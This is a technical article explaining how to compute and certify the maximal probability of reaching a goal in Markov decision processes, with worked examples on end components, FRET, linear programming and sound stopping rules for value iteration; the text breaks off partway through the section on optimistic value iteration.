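# Maximizing the Probability of Reaching a Goal in Planning, Temporal-Logic Control and Reinforcement Learning

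## Goals, dead ends and success probability

Maximizing the probability of reaching a goal is a basic objective in decision-making under uncertainty. An agent acts in steps, chance partly decides where each step leads, and the designer rates a way of acting by the probability that it ever brings the agent to a goal. Researchers in automated planning call this objective MAXPROB. In probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that verifies systems with random behavior, the highest achievable probability is called the maximal reachability probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, presents it as one of the simplest queries such a tool can answer. Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers also use the objective, often with goals more complex than reaching a particular state,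 such as rules about what must happen over time.

The more familiar objective in planning is to reach the goal using as little time or other resources as possible. This works well as long as the agent can always still reach the goal. Success probability becomes important when the agent can enter a state from which it can never reach the goal.

### A model with three states

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a transition probability T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In a goal-oriented MDP, some states are goals. They are absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there and incurs no further cost.

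A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It is also called a strategy, scheduler or controller. A policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, but when the only objective is to reach a goal, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and uses no randomness.

A robot is at the top of an icy ramp with a charging dock at the bottom and an open stairwell beside it. The states are *top*, *dock* and *stairwell*. The dock is the goal, and a robot in the stairwell stays there. At the top, the robot has two actions.

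| Action at the top | Reaches the dock | Falls into the stairwell | Slides back to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| dash | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| creep | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The success probability of a policy π from state s, written $P^\pi(s)$, is the sum over steps 1, 2, 3, … of the probability of first entering the goal at that step. A robot that always dashes succeeds with probability 0.7. One that always creeps succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + … = 0.8. Creeping is better, even though a single try reaches the dock with probability only 0.4.

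Nobody wants to add up an infinite series for every policy. The Bellman equation replaces the series with a condition that links each state to its neighbors. Write $P^*(s)$ for the highest success probability that any policy achieves from s. At a goal $P^*$ equals 1, and everywhere else

$$P^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s').$$

Each action's value is the average of the best success probabilities from the states it may lead to, weighted by how likely each state is. The best success probability from the current state is the largest of these values. For the top of the ramp, the equation is $P^* = \max(0.7,\ 0.4 + 0.5\,P^*)$, and its solution is $P^* = 0.8$.

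Value iteration finds the solution by using the equation as an update rule. It starts with 1 for the dock and 0 for the other two states, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the current values. The first sweep gives the top max(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7, with dash as the better action. The second gives max(0.7, 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.75, and creep is now better. The next two give 0.775 and 0.7875, and every sweep after the first halves the distance to 0.8. After k sweeps, the value is the best chance of reaching the dock within k steps, so a robot with only one step left should dash.

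For the stairwell, the Bellman equation only requires the value to equal itself. Any number satisfies this, so the equation can have wrong solutions. Value iteration avoids them in this example because it starts from 0.

### The classical shortest-path problem

When each action has a cost C(s, a), the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is to find the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected total cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave the problem this name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, and they trace it to Eaton and Zadeh, who studied a pursuer that must intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Eaton and Zadeh turned the moving target into a fixed one by treating the pair of positions as the state. Before the name SSP, other authors had called it the first passage problem and transient programming.

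The cost version has its own Bellman equation, with a minimum in place of the maximum and the cost of the action added in:

$$J^*(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J^*(s') \Big].$$

Two conditions make an MDP with an absorbing, cost-free goal a classical SSP:

1. At least one proper policy exists, that is, a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.
2. Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

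The first condition guarantees that some policy can reach the goal. The second rules out avoiding the goal forever at no cost. If the robot could wait at the top of the ramp forever at zero cost, any attempt to reach the dock would cost more, so the minimum-cost policy would never set out. Since the second condition is hard to check directly, most solvers require every action outside the goal to have a positive cost. On a road map, where moves have no random outcomes, the two conditions reduce to requiring that every node has a route to the destination and that no loop has zero or negative length.

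Under these conditions, and a technical one that always holds for finite action sets, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that the optimal costs are the only solution of the Bellman equation, that value iteration converges to them from any starting values, and that some proper policy is optimal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) still assumes that a proper policy exists but allows loops with zero or negative cost. In that setting, value iteration may not converge to the optimal costs, and the best policy may be improper.

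### When every policy costs infinity

The ramp breaks the first condition, because no policy gets a robot out of the stairwell. A dead end is a state $s$ with $P^*(s) = 0$, meaning that no policy can reach the goal from it. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes this from the weaker notion of a dead end for one particular policy. For example, a robot whose policy is to sit still at the top of the ramp will never reach the dock, but the top is not a dead end because a different policy could reach it.

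How much harm dead ends do depends on whether the agent can steer clear of them.

Some problems have no dead ends. In the ordinary blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a robot arm restacks blocks, a dropped block lands on the table and the arm can pick it up again. Mishaps only cause delays, so the classical theory applies unchanged, and a planner can ignore the probabilities and replan whenever something goes wrong. Planning researchers have called such problems "probabilistically uninteresting".

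In others, the dead ends are avoidable. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses the tireworld problem, in which a car has a 40% chance of a flat tire on every move and only some places stock spares. In its example, a safe route to the goal exists, but a greedy planner can still choose an unsafe one. The ramp problem also belongs here if the building has an elevator that is certain to take the robot to the dock at a cost of 6. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) shows that cost still ranks policies sensibly in such problems, because policies that risk the dead end have infinite cost and safe ones have finite cost. However, plain value iteration over the whole state space no longer converges, because the stairwell's cost grows without limit. Restricting the computation to states reachable from the start does not help, since the stairwell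 is one of them. Search methods that work outward from the start state can still succeed, because the dead end drops out of the plan under consideration as its cost grows.

Without the elevator, the dead end is unavoidable. If each step costs 1, including every step the robot lies in the stairwell, a fall has infinite total cost. Dashing and creeping both carry a positive probability of falling, and any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so both have infinite expected cost. More generally, when a dead end is unavoidable, no policy is proper from the start state, and under the second SSP condition every improper policy has infinite expected cost, so a policy that fails once in a million runs gets the same score as one that always fails.

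Truncating the sum of costs does not obviously help. Over the first 1,000 steps, the dashing robot's average total cost is about 301 and the creeping robot's is about 202, which ranks them correctly. One could also rank policies by their long-run average cost per step, which is 0.3 for dashing and 0.2 for creeping. But these averages match the failure probabilities only because each step in the stairwell costs exactly 1. With two kinds of dead end that had different costs per step, the ranking could change.

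Stopping the cost count when the robot falls is worse. Dashing then has an average cost of 1 and creeping an average cost of 2, so cost minimization picks the policy that fails more often, and a quick way to fail would score best of all. The same problem arises in the running example of Volk and colleagues, a cooperative children's game in which players try to gather fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Storm computes that the full game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, depending on how the players choose, but the count ends with either side's victory, so it doesn't distinguish winning from losing. The maximum probability of winning, 0.6314, is more informative. It is below 1 because the die can always favor the raven.

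### MAXPROB and why planners adopted it

Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) named the MAXPROB problem in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*. The problem is to find a policy whose success probability equals $P^*(s)$, ignoring costs. If the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches a goal and 0 otherwise, its expected total reward equals its probability of success. Solving MAXPROB also identifies the dead ends, the states where $P^*(s) = 0$, which a designer seldom knows in advance.

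A motivating example for MAXPROB is the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. An operator can insert control rods, adjust the coolant level and take other actions, and wants the sequence most likely to end in a safe shutdown. Minimizing expected cost instead would require assigning a cost to each action and, much harder, to a failed shutdown. If the cost of failure is set too low, the plan accepts risks for trivial savings. MAXPROB requires neither kind of cost. However, because its actions have zero cost, inserting a rod and raising it again forms a zero-cost loop, so the problem falls outside the SSP class and loses that class's guarantees.

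A second case, from the 2012 paper, is an expedition to the top of Mount Everest. The difficulty is more that the climbers refuse to put a cost on failure than that the cost is hard to estimate. If death counts as infinitely bad and every route carries some risk of it, every route has infinite expected cost, so the natural way to compare routes is by the probability of reaching the top.

Competitions pushed the field in the same direction. The International Planning Competition, which tests planning programs on previously unseen problems, added a probabilistic track in 2004. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the input language designed for the track. In this language, a goal stated without further instructions means that the planner should maximize the probability of achieving it. The organizers ran each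 planner 30 times per problem. On goal problems, the score was the percentage of runs that succeeded. A separate group of reward problems also counted action costs.

One of their test problems, exploding blocksworld, illustrates this scoring. Each block carries a charge that goes off with probability 0.3 when the arm puts the block down, destroying whatever lies beneath. A block whose charge has gone off is safe from then on. The textbook method for blocksworld starts by spreading all the blocks on the table. After seven blocks, the probability that the table has been destroyed, making the goal unreachable, is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. The best plan sets off charges on top of unneeded blocks, but it must still take two risks that each succeed with probability 0.7, so even an optimal planner reaches the goal with probability only 0.49.

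Even with that scoring, a program that ignored the probabilities and replanned after each unexpected outcome came first overall in 2004. Younes and colleagues attribute this mainly to the large share of noisy classical problems in the test set.

In 2006 the organizers ranked planners only by their number of successful runs. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) reports that the winner, FPG, completed 2,199 of 4,050 runs, or 54%, against 34% for the runner-up. Bryce and Buffet (2008), in *6th International Planning Competition*, framed the 2008 problems as stochastic shortest paths with a large reward for each success and a large cost for each failure, and raised the number of runs per problem to 100. According to Kolobov and colleagues, the planner with the highest share of successful runs won on exploding blocksworld, so the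 ranking there used a sampled estimate of the MAXPROB objective. Sampling error matters when results are close. For a planner whose true success probability is 50%, the standard error on a single problem is about 9 percentage points with 30 runs and 5 with 100.

In the 2008 International Planning Competition, the goal of one driving problem failed to require that the agent be alive at the end, according to the errata on the competition's *Results* page. Dying unlocked an action called "ghostTeleport", which let the agent go anywhere at low cost, and a planner that exploited this was correctly maximizing the stated objective.

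Later competitions scored planners by accumulated reward. In Scott Sanner's *IPPC 2014 Final Results Analysis (and 2011 Comparison)*, a run on a shortest-path problem loses 1 point per action and scores −40 if it has not reached the goal within 40 steps. Arriving on the 39th action scores only one point more than never arriving, so the scoring gives little reward for a slow, safe route. Researchers still report success rate where dead ends matter, as the 2025 landmark study does over 75 runs per problem.

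### What a designer has to decide

MAXPROB ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal. The designer still has to compute $P^*$ even though the Bellman equation also has incorrect solutions, know when the computed value is accurate enough to rely on, and find a good policy when the model has too many states to list. Often several policies tie for the highest success probability, and cost can then break the tie. A designer who can assign a finite penalty to failure may prefer a slightly lower success probability in exchange for a much lower cost.

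Goals that involve order or repetition, such as "visit B again and again and always avoid A", need a formal language, usually linear temporal logic (LTL). When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from experience, and its designers must work out what reward to give it and what they can guarantee about the result. A computed success probability is also only as accurate as the model used to compute it. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone with two routes to its target. Both work if every command takes effect, but one passes so close to some trees that a gust of wind could end the flight.

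MAXPROB ranks a policy with success probability 0.9999 above one with 0.999, no matter how much extra time, fuel or disruption the first involves. It ranks two policies equally if both reach the goal with probability 1, even if one is far more wasteful. A designer therefore needs to know what an agent that maximizes this probability does once success is almost certain, and whether a goal that is either met or not met limits its effort at all.

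## Computing the highest possible success probability

On the icy ramp, any value for the stairwell satisfies the Bellman equation. A solver can fix this by finding the states with no path to the goal and setting their values to 0. This does not remove every false solution, because some involve states from which the agent can still succeed.

### Why the equation has several solutions

Suppose a robot can walk freely between two rooms, *s* and *t*. The only exit is a hatch in *t*, which leads to the goal with probability 0.7 and to a dead end with probability 0.3. The robot can do no better than go through the hatch, so the correct value of both rooms is 0.7. With the dead end at 0, the Bellman equations are

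$$P(s) = P(t), \qquad P(t) = \max(P(s),\ 0.7).$$

Both equations hold when the two rooms have the value 0.7. They also hold at 0.8, 0.95 and 1, because room *s* takes its value from *t*, and *t* can take its value from *s*.

The result of value iteration therefore depends on the starting values. If both rooms start at 0, the first sweep gives *t* the value 0.7, the second gives *s* the same value, and then nothing changes. If both start at 1, walking to the other room has value 1 and the hatch has value 0.7, so both rooms stay at 1. If *s* starts at 0.9 and *t* at 0, the values never settle, because from the third sweep on, the values 0.9 and 0.7 switch rooms in every sweep.

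The correct values are always the smallest solution. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard result as its starting point. Value iteration from 0 rises toward the smallest solution and never exceeds it, because the value after k sweeps is the highest probability of success within k steps. These lower bounds alone don't show how far they are from the correct values, so a sound stopping rule also needs upper bounds that decrease toward those values. Search methods that avoid listing every state need upper bounds too, and both they and the stopping rule have to deal with the false solutions.

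A false value can also spread to states outside the loop. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example in which two states form a loop like the two rooms, with a true value of 0.5. A third state reaches the goal directly with probability 0.2, enters the loop with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. Its true value is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the loop has the false value 1, the third state gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and every equation still holds, even though the dead ends are already set to 0. Haddad and Monmege point out that a theorem in a model-checking textbook overlooks this problem.

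### End components

What the two rooms have in common with the stairwell is that the robot can stay there for as long as it likes. The general notion is an end component. It consists of a non-empty set of states R and a non-empty set of actions B available in those states, with two properties:

- No action in B has any chance of leading out of R.
- From every state in R, the agent can get to every other state in R using only actions in B.

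The two rooms and the two walking actions form an end component. The hatch is available in *t* but is not part of the component. The goal and the dead end, where the robot stays put, are also end components.

A maximal end component is an end component that is not contained in any larger one. If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, so each state belongs to at most one maximal end component. These sets matter because, under any policy, the agent eventually enters some maximal end component and stays in it forever with probability 1, an older result that Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) recall in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. In the example, the agent always ends up at the goal, in the dead end or walking between the rooms forever.

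A chance of returning to the same state is not enough to make an end component. A robot that creeps on the ramp slides back to the top with probability 0.5, but it cannot be sure of staying there, because the same action may also take it to the dock or the stairwell. The equation for the top therefore has only one solution once the stairwell's value is set to 0. Starting from 1, value iteration gives 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825, and approaches the correct value of 0.8. Each sweep shrinks the error because part of the probability leaves the top, whereas none has to leave the two rooms.

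The classical algorithm for finding all maximal end components works on the graph of the model. It requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

1. Put the whole model on a list of pieces to examine.
2. Take a piece off the list and delete every action that has any chance of leading out of it.
3. Split what remains into strongly connected components, the largest groups of states in which every state has a path to every other.
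4. If there is only one such group, record the piece as a maximal end component. Otherwise, put each group back on the list with its remaining actions.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

At first no action leads out of the model, so the algorithm deletes nothing and splits the model into three groups: the two rooms, the goal, and the dead end. It then processes the two rooms and deletes the hatch. The walking actions still connect *s* and *t*, so the rooms are a maximal end component. On the ramp, the top forms its own group, but dashing and creeping can both lead out of it. Deleting them leaves the top with no actions, so it is not an end component under the definition above.

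Deleting actions can break connections, so the algorithm may have to split the same region many times. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) avoids some of this repeated work. Its algorithm picks a state and computes the set of states reachable from it. An action that may lead into this set from outside cannot belong to any end component, because there is no way back out. The algorithm deletes such actions immediately, whereas the classical version first finishes the whole split. The worst-case complexity is unchanged, but with a time limit of 240 seconds, the new version solved 19 more models than the classical one on a benchmark of 368. On the 149 models that both solved, it was 3.81 times as fast on average. Both versions are symbolic, meaning that they store sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them.

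For models stored as ordinary graphs, *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) gives a randomized algorithm whose expected running time is almost proportional to the number of edges. *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs* (2024) presents an implementation with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

### Merging each component into one state

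All states of an end component have the same highest success probability, because an agent in any of them can reach any other with probability 1 and then act optimally from there. A solver can therefore replace the component with a single state that keeps only the actions that might lead out of the component.

In *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) prove that this operation preserves the success probabilities, provided that the solver treats two cases separately. A component that contains a goal gets the value 1. Any other component that has no actions left after the merge gets the value 0, since the agent can never leave it. Solvers usually merge all such components into one failure state.

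In the example, the two rooms become one state whose only action is the hatch. Its equation is P = 0.7, so iteration starting from 1 now reaches the correct value. If the hatch could also drop the robot back into one of the rooms, the merged state would return to itself with that probability, as the top of the ramp does when the robot creeps.

Haddad and Monmege prove that only one solution remains after merging. They first show that, under every policy, the agent now reaches either the goal or the failure state with probability 1. These two states form the bottom layer. Each higher layer contains the remaining states in which every action has some chance of moving to a lower layer. Every state belongs to a layer, because any states left over would each have an action that surely stays among them. They would then contain an end component, and merging has already removed those. Let $I$ be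 the number of layers above the bottom one and $\eta$ the smallest positive transition probability. Under any policy, the agent reaches the goal or the failure state within $I$ steps with probability at least $\eta^I$. The probability that it has reached neither after $nI$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

Now suppose that x and y are two solutions, both equal to 1 at the goal and 0 at the failure state. In each state, let the agent take the action that is best according to x. Then x(s) equals the average of x over the next states, while y(s) is at least the average of y over them, because y(s) is a maximum over all actions. Subtracting gives

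$$x(s) - y(s) \le \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[x(s') - y(s')\big].$$

Applying this n times shows that the difference at s is no larger than the average difference after n steps. For large n, the agent has almost certainly reached the goal or failed by then, and the difference is 0 in both cases. So x is nowhere larger than y. The same argument with x and y swapped shows that y is nowhere larger than x.

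The proof fails for the unmerged rooms. If x is 1 in both, the best action according to x is to keep walking, so the robot never reaches a state where the two solutions have to agree.

Merging works because one agent makes all the choices inside a component. Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger (2024) explain in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* that two states of the same end component can have different values in a game where an opponent controls some of the states. Algorithms for such games instead lower the estimates in part of a component to the value of its best exit, a step called deflating. FRET, an earlier planning algorithm, lowers estimates in a similar way.

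### FRET: removing traps during the search

Merging every end component in advance normally requires going through the whole state space. Planners want to avoid this when they know the start state and expect a good policy to visit only a small part of the model. The usual search methods for stochastic shortest path problems do not work directly on MAXPROB, so *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking And Planning* uses FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps"). Kolobov and colleagues introduced FRET in the same paper as MAXPROB.

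FRET starts from optimistic values, meaning values that are nowhere below the correct ones, and alternates between two steps.

In the find-and-revise step, the algorithm begins at the start state and follows the actions that currently have the highest value. It updates the value of any state it finds that does not satisfy the Bellman equation. The step ends when every state reachable through these actions satisfies the equation. The values may still be wrong, as in the two-room example.

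In the eliminate-traps step, FRET draws the graph of all states reachable from the start through best-rated actions, including all ties, and splits it into strongly connected components. A trap is a component that contains no goal and that no best-rated action leaves. What happens next depends on the other actions in the trap:

- If no action of any kind leads out, the trap is permanent. Its states are dead ends, and FRET gives them the value of a dead end.
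- If some lower-rated action leads out, the trap is transient. FRET gives all its states the value of the best such exit.

Lowering the value estimates in a transient trap to that of its best exit never makes them too low. A policy that reaches the goal from inside the trap has to leave through some exit, and the best exit's estimate is still at least as high as its correct value. The same estimate applies to every state in the trap because moving around inside it doesn't reduce the probability of reaching the goal. The new estimate is also lower than the old one, since otherwise the exit would have been among the best-rated actions. Kolobov and colleagues prove that repeating the two steps leads to the optimal values.

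Their worked example uses rewards instead of probabilities. The aim is to maximize total reward over policies that are certain to reach the goal, so a dead end has the value −∞. From the start state s0, one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a pair of states, s1 and s2. Another gives 0.5 and leads to the pair s3 and s4. Moves within a pair give 0. No action leads out of s1 and s2, while moving from s4 to the goal gives −1. The initial values are 4 for s0, 2 for s1 and s2, 1 for s3 and s4, and 0 for the goal.

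| Step | s0 | s1 and s2 | s3 and s4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 1, find and revise | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 1, eliminate traps | 4 | −∞ | 1 |
| Round 2, find and revise | 1.5 | −∞ | 1 |
| Round 2, eliminate traps | 1.5 | −∞ | −1 |
| Round 3, find and revise | −0.5 | −∞ | −1 |

The initial values already satisfy the Bellman equation, so the first find-and-revise step changes nothing. The best-rated actions lead from s0 to s1 and s2, which form a permanent trap, so the algorithm sets their values to −∞. The other action at s0 is then the best one, with value 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. It leads to s3 and s4, where moving between the two states has value 1 and taking the exit has value −1. This trap is transient, so the algorithm lowers both states to the exit's value of −1. The value of s0 then drops to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The exit from s4 is now among the best-rated actions, no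 trap is left, and the values are correct.

For MAXPROB, the value of a dead end is 0 instead of −∞. Suppose FRET starts with 1 for every state in the two-room example, including the dead end. The hatch is rated as highly as walking, since both of its outcomes have value 1. The rooms are not yet a trap, because a best-rated action leaves them, but the dead end is a permanent trap, so its value drops to 0. In the second round, the hatch is worth 0.7 and walking is still worth 1, so the rooms are now a transient trap, and both their values drop to 0.7. In the third round, the only trap is the dead end, whose value is already 0, so nothing changes and FRET stops.

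FRET only has to deal with the traps that its current best actions lead into, so how much of the model it examines depends on how good the initial estimates are. It can also merge each trap it finds into one state to speed up later rounds. The 2014 algorithm from Brázdil and colleagues likewise merges end components as it finds them. It simulates paths through the model and occasionally looks for end components among the states visited so far. During this check, it treats every unvisited neighbor as a state the agent cannot leave, so any component it finds entirely among the visited states is a real end component of the full model.

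### A linear program that counts visits

False solutions do not arise if the solver works with expected numbers of visits instead of values. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before it reaches the goal or gives up, and let T(s, a, G) be the probability that this action leads straight to a goal. The highest success probability from the start state s₀ is the optimum of this linear program:

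$$\text{maximize } \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s,a,G)$$

subject to x(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s that is not a goal,

$$\sum_a x(s,a) \;\le\; [s = s_0] + \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s).$$

The bracket is 1 for the start state and 0 for all others. The constraint means that the agent cannot act in a state more often than it arrives there, counting the start as one arrival. It may act less often, which means that it sometimes gives up. The sum to maximize is the expected number of arrivals at the goal. The agent arrives there at most once, so this number is the probability of reaching the goal.

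For a robot that starts in *s*, let u be the expected number of walks from *s* to *t*, v the expected number of walks back, and h the expected number of times the robot uses the hatch. The program maximizes 0.7h subject to u ≤ 1 + v and v + h ≤ u. The constraints imply h ≤ 1, so the optimum is 0.7. The robot achieves it whether it goes straight to the hatch (u = 1, v = 0) or first walks back and forth five times (u = 6, v = 5), since the extra walks increase u and v but not the probability of reaching the goal.

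Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimum. Here the dual has one variable per state and minimizes P(s₀) under the condition that no action's average exceeds the value of the state where it is taken. For the rooms, 1 and 0.7 both meet this condition, and minimizing gives 0.7.

Linear programming, unlike value iteration, gives exact answers in polynomial time. In practice, it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states, according to the 2024 paper by Brázdil and colleagues.

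### From correct values to a policy that succeeds

Even with correct values, choosing a best-rated action in each state can produce a policy that always fails. In the example, both rooms now have value 0.7. In *t*, the hatch has value 0.7, and so does walking back to *s*, because the robot could return and use the hatch later. If the policy always breaks this tie by walking back, the robot circles forever and succeeds with probability 0. An agent that replans at every step can face the same tie on every visit and postpone the exit forever. FRET's final values have the same problem, since circling between s3 and s4 has value −1, the same as leaving for the goal.

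This does not happen in a classical stochastic shortest path problem with positive costs, where each detour makes the total worse. In MAXPROB a detour is free, so the solver has to make sure separately that the policy makes progress. Kolobov and colleagues do this by building the policy backward from the goal. For MAXPROB, the procedure is:

1. Mark the goal states as finished. Set aside the states with value 0, where any action will do.
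2. Find an unfinished state with a best-rated action that has some chance of leading directly to a finished state.
3. Assign that action to the state and mark the state as finished.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every state with a positive value is finished.

In the two-room example, only the goal is finished at first. Walking from *t* leads to *s*, which is unfinished, so the procedure must assign the hatch to *t*. Once *t* is finished, the procedure can assign *s* the walk to *t*.

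Both requirements in step 2 are necessary. Without the value requirement, the procedure could select dashing on the ramp, which is more likely than creeping to reach the dock in one step but has a lower value. If the procedure used only values and did not require progress, it could select actions that circle between the rooms.

The resulting policy reaches the goal with the highest possible probability. From every state with a positive value, the agent has some chance of moving to a state that the procedure finished earlier, and a series of such moves ends at the goal. Since the number of states is finite, the agent eventually reaches either the goal, which has value 1, or a state with value 0, with probability 1. Best-rated actions keep the average value constant from one step to the next, so the value at the start equals the probability of ending at the goal.

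If the solver has merged the end components, the solution of the smaller model gives an exit for each merged state but not how to reach it. For components with an exit, the agent in the 2014 paper by Brázdil and colleagues chooses at random among the component's internal actions until it reaches the state with that exit, which happens with probability 1. The linear program gives a policy directly. In each state, the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their expected counts. With v = 5 and h = 1, a robot in *t* uses the hatch with probability 1/6 on each visit. It wastes some time but is certain to go through eventually.

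Chatterjee and colleagues use the same idea of progress to check a solver's output. To support a claim that the success probabilities are at least the stated values, the solver supplies each state's distance to the goal along with its value. The checker verifies that no state's value exceeds the average value of the next states under its best action. It also verifies the distances, counting only steps that some value-preserving action can take, and requires every state with a positive value to have a finite distance. They proved with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that no false claim can pass. For the two rooms, the value 0.7 passes with distance 1 for *t* and 2 for *s*. The value 1 fails because the hatch would lower it to 0.7, which leaves only the walking actions. These never reach the goal, so both distances are infinite.

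## Deciding when the computed probability can be trusted

Value iteration gets closer to the highest success probability with every sweep but may never reach it exactly, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to stop once no state's value changes by more than a small tolerance in a sweep. Hartmanns and Kaminski report in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) that most probabilistic model checkers use a default tolerance of one in a million. This limits only the size of the last change. Many more changes of similar size might have followed, so the answer may be much less accurate than the tolerance suggests.

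### When small changes add up

A robot is trying to open a worn lock. Each attempt opens the lock with probability 0.001 and breaks it with probability 0.001. Otherwise nothing changes and the robot tries again. Opening and breaking are equally likely, so the success probability is 0.5.

Starting from 0, the k-th sweep of value iteration adds 0.001 × 0.998ᵏ⁻¹, the probability that the lock opens on exactly the k-th attempt. This addition drops below the tolerance of one in a million after about 3,450 sweeps. The computed value is then about 0.4995 instead of 0.5, so the error is about 500 times the tolerance. The error is this large because each further sweep would add 0.998 times as much as the one before, which totals 0.998/0.002 = 499 times the last addition. If an attempt leaves everything unchanged with probability p, the error is p/(1 − p) times the last addition. This ratio grows without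 limit as p approaches 1, so no tolerance is safe for every model. Measuring the change relative to the current value hardly helps, since the program then stops after about 3,800 sweeps with an error of 0.00025.

In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) show the same failure in two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm. On a small MDP whose correct answer is 0.75, both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of one in a million and 0.7497 with a tolerance of one in a hundred million. The rule is still used because value iteration converges fast enough on most case studies to give an accurate answer, but the output does not show whether a particular answer is accurate.

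### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration runs value iteration twice in parallel. One run starts from 0 and gives lower bounds, while the other starts from 1 everywhere except at the dead ends and gives upper bounds. When the bounds are less than 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of the correct value.

For the lock, the bounds after k sweeps are 0.5 × (1 − 0.998ᵏ) and 0.5 × (1 + 0.998ᵏ). The gap between them, 0.998ᵏ, is the probability that the robot is still trying. With ε set to one in a million, the algorithm stops after 6,555 sweeps, nearly twice as many as under the unsafe rule. A designer who must guarantee a success probability should quote the lower bound instead of the midpoint, because some policy is certain to achieve at least that probability.

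The solver has to merge end components first, since the upper bound in the two rooms with the hatch would otherwise stay at 1. After merging, the layer argument from the previous section limits the number of sweeps in advance. With I layers and smallest transition probability η, the gap after nI sweeps is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ. For the lock, this guarantees an answer within 13,116 sweeps, twice the actual number. For a model with ten layers and a smallest probability of 0.1, the limit is more than a trillion sweeps. Most models converge far sooner, but Quatmann and Katoen's small example still took both tools about 300,000 sweeps.

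The 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues uses the same pair of bounds but updates them only along the paths it simulates. It follows the actions with the highest upper bounds and stops when the two bounds at the start state are less than ε apart. The bounds at other states may still be far apart.

### Sound value iteration

Most of the sweeps on the lock repeat the same calculation. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and returns the robot to its starting point with probability 0.998. The total probability of success is therefore a geometric series, 0.001 × (1 + 0.998 + 0.998² + …) = 0.001/0.002 = 0.5.

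Quatmann and Katoen turned this into a general method. Consider first a model without choices, and call a state undecided if it is neither a goal nor a dead end. Let $R_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps, and $Q_k(s)$ the probability of still being undecided after k steps. If the success probabilities of all undecided states lie between l and u, then

$$R_k(s) + Q_k(s)\,l \;\le\; P(s) \;\le\; R_k(s) + Q_k(s)\,u.$$

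The derivation of u starts from the undecided state with the highest success probability, V. To succeed from there, the agent must either reach the goal within k steps or still be undecided after k steps, and an undecided agent's chance of success is at most V. So V ≤ R + QV, which gives V ≤ R/(1 − Q). Since the best state is unknown, the algorithm sets u to the largest value of R/(1 − Q) over all undecided states and l to the smallest.

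The lock has only one undecided state, so l and u both equal the answer, 0.5, after a single step. In a chain of three undecided states from the same paper, the probabilities R of success within three steps are 0.00003, 0.003 and 0.3, and the probabilities Q of still being undecided are 0.99996, 0.996 and 0.6. R/(1 − Q) is 0.75 for all three states, so the algorithm has the exact answer after three steps.

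When the agent can choose between actions, the algorithm picks those that maximize $R_k + Q_k u$, because the success probability within k steps alone would undervalue policies that are promising but take longer to succeed. Lowering u can change which action is best, so an upper bound computed from the current policy may be too low. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the highest success probability is 0.5, but the formula applied to the current policy gives an upper bound of 0.29. To avoid this error, the algorithm computes the smallest u for which its chosen actions are still the best, 0.75 in this example, and never lowers u below it.

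On 130 benchmark instances, sound value iteration was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

### Optimistic value iteration

Since ordinary value iteration is usually accurate, Hartmanns and Kaminski keep it and add a check at the end.

1. Run value iteration from 0 until the values barely change.
2. Guess an upper bound for every state by adding a small amount to its value.
3. Apply further sweeps to the guess. If a sweep raises no state's value, the guess is a correct upper bound.
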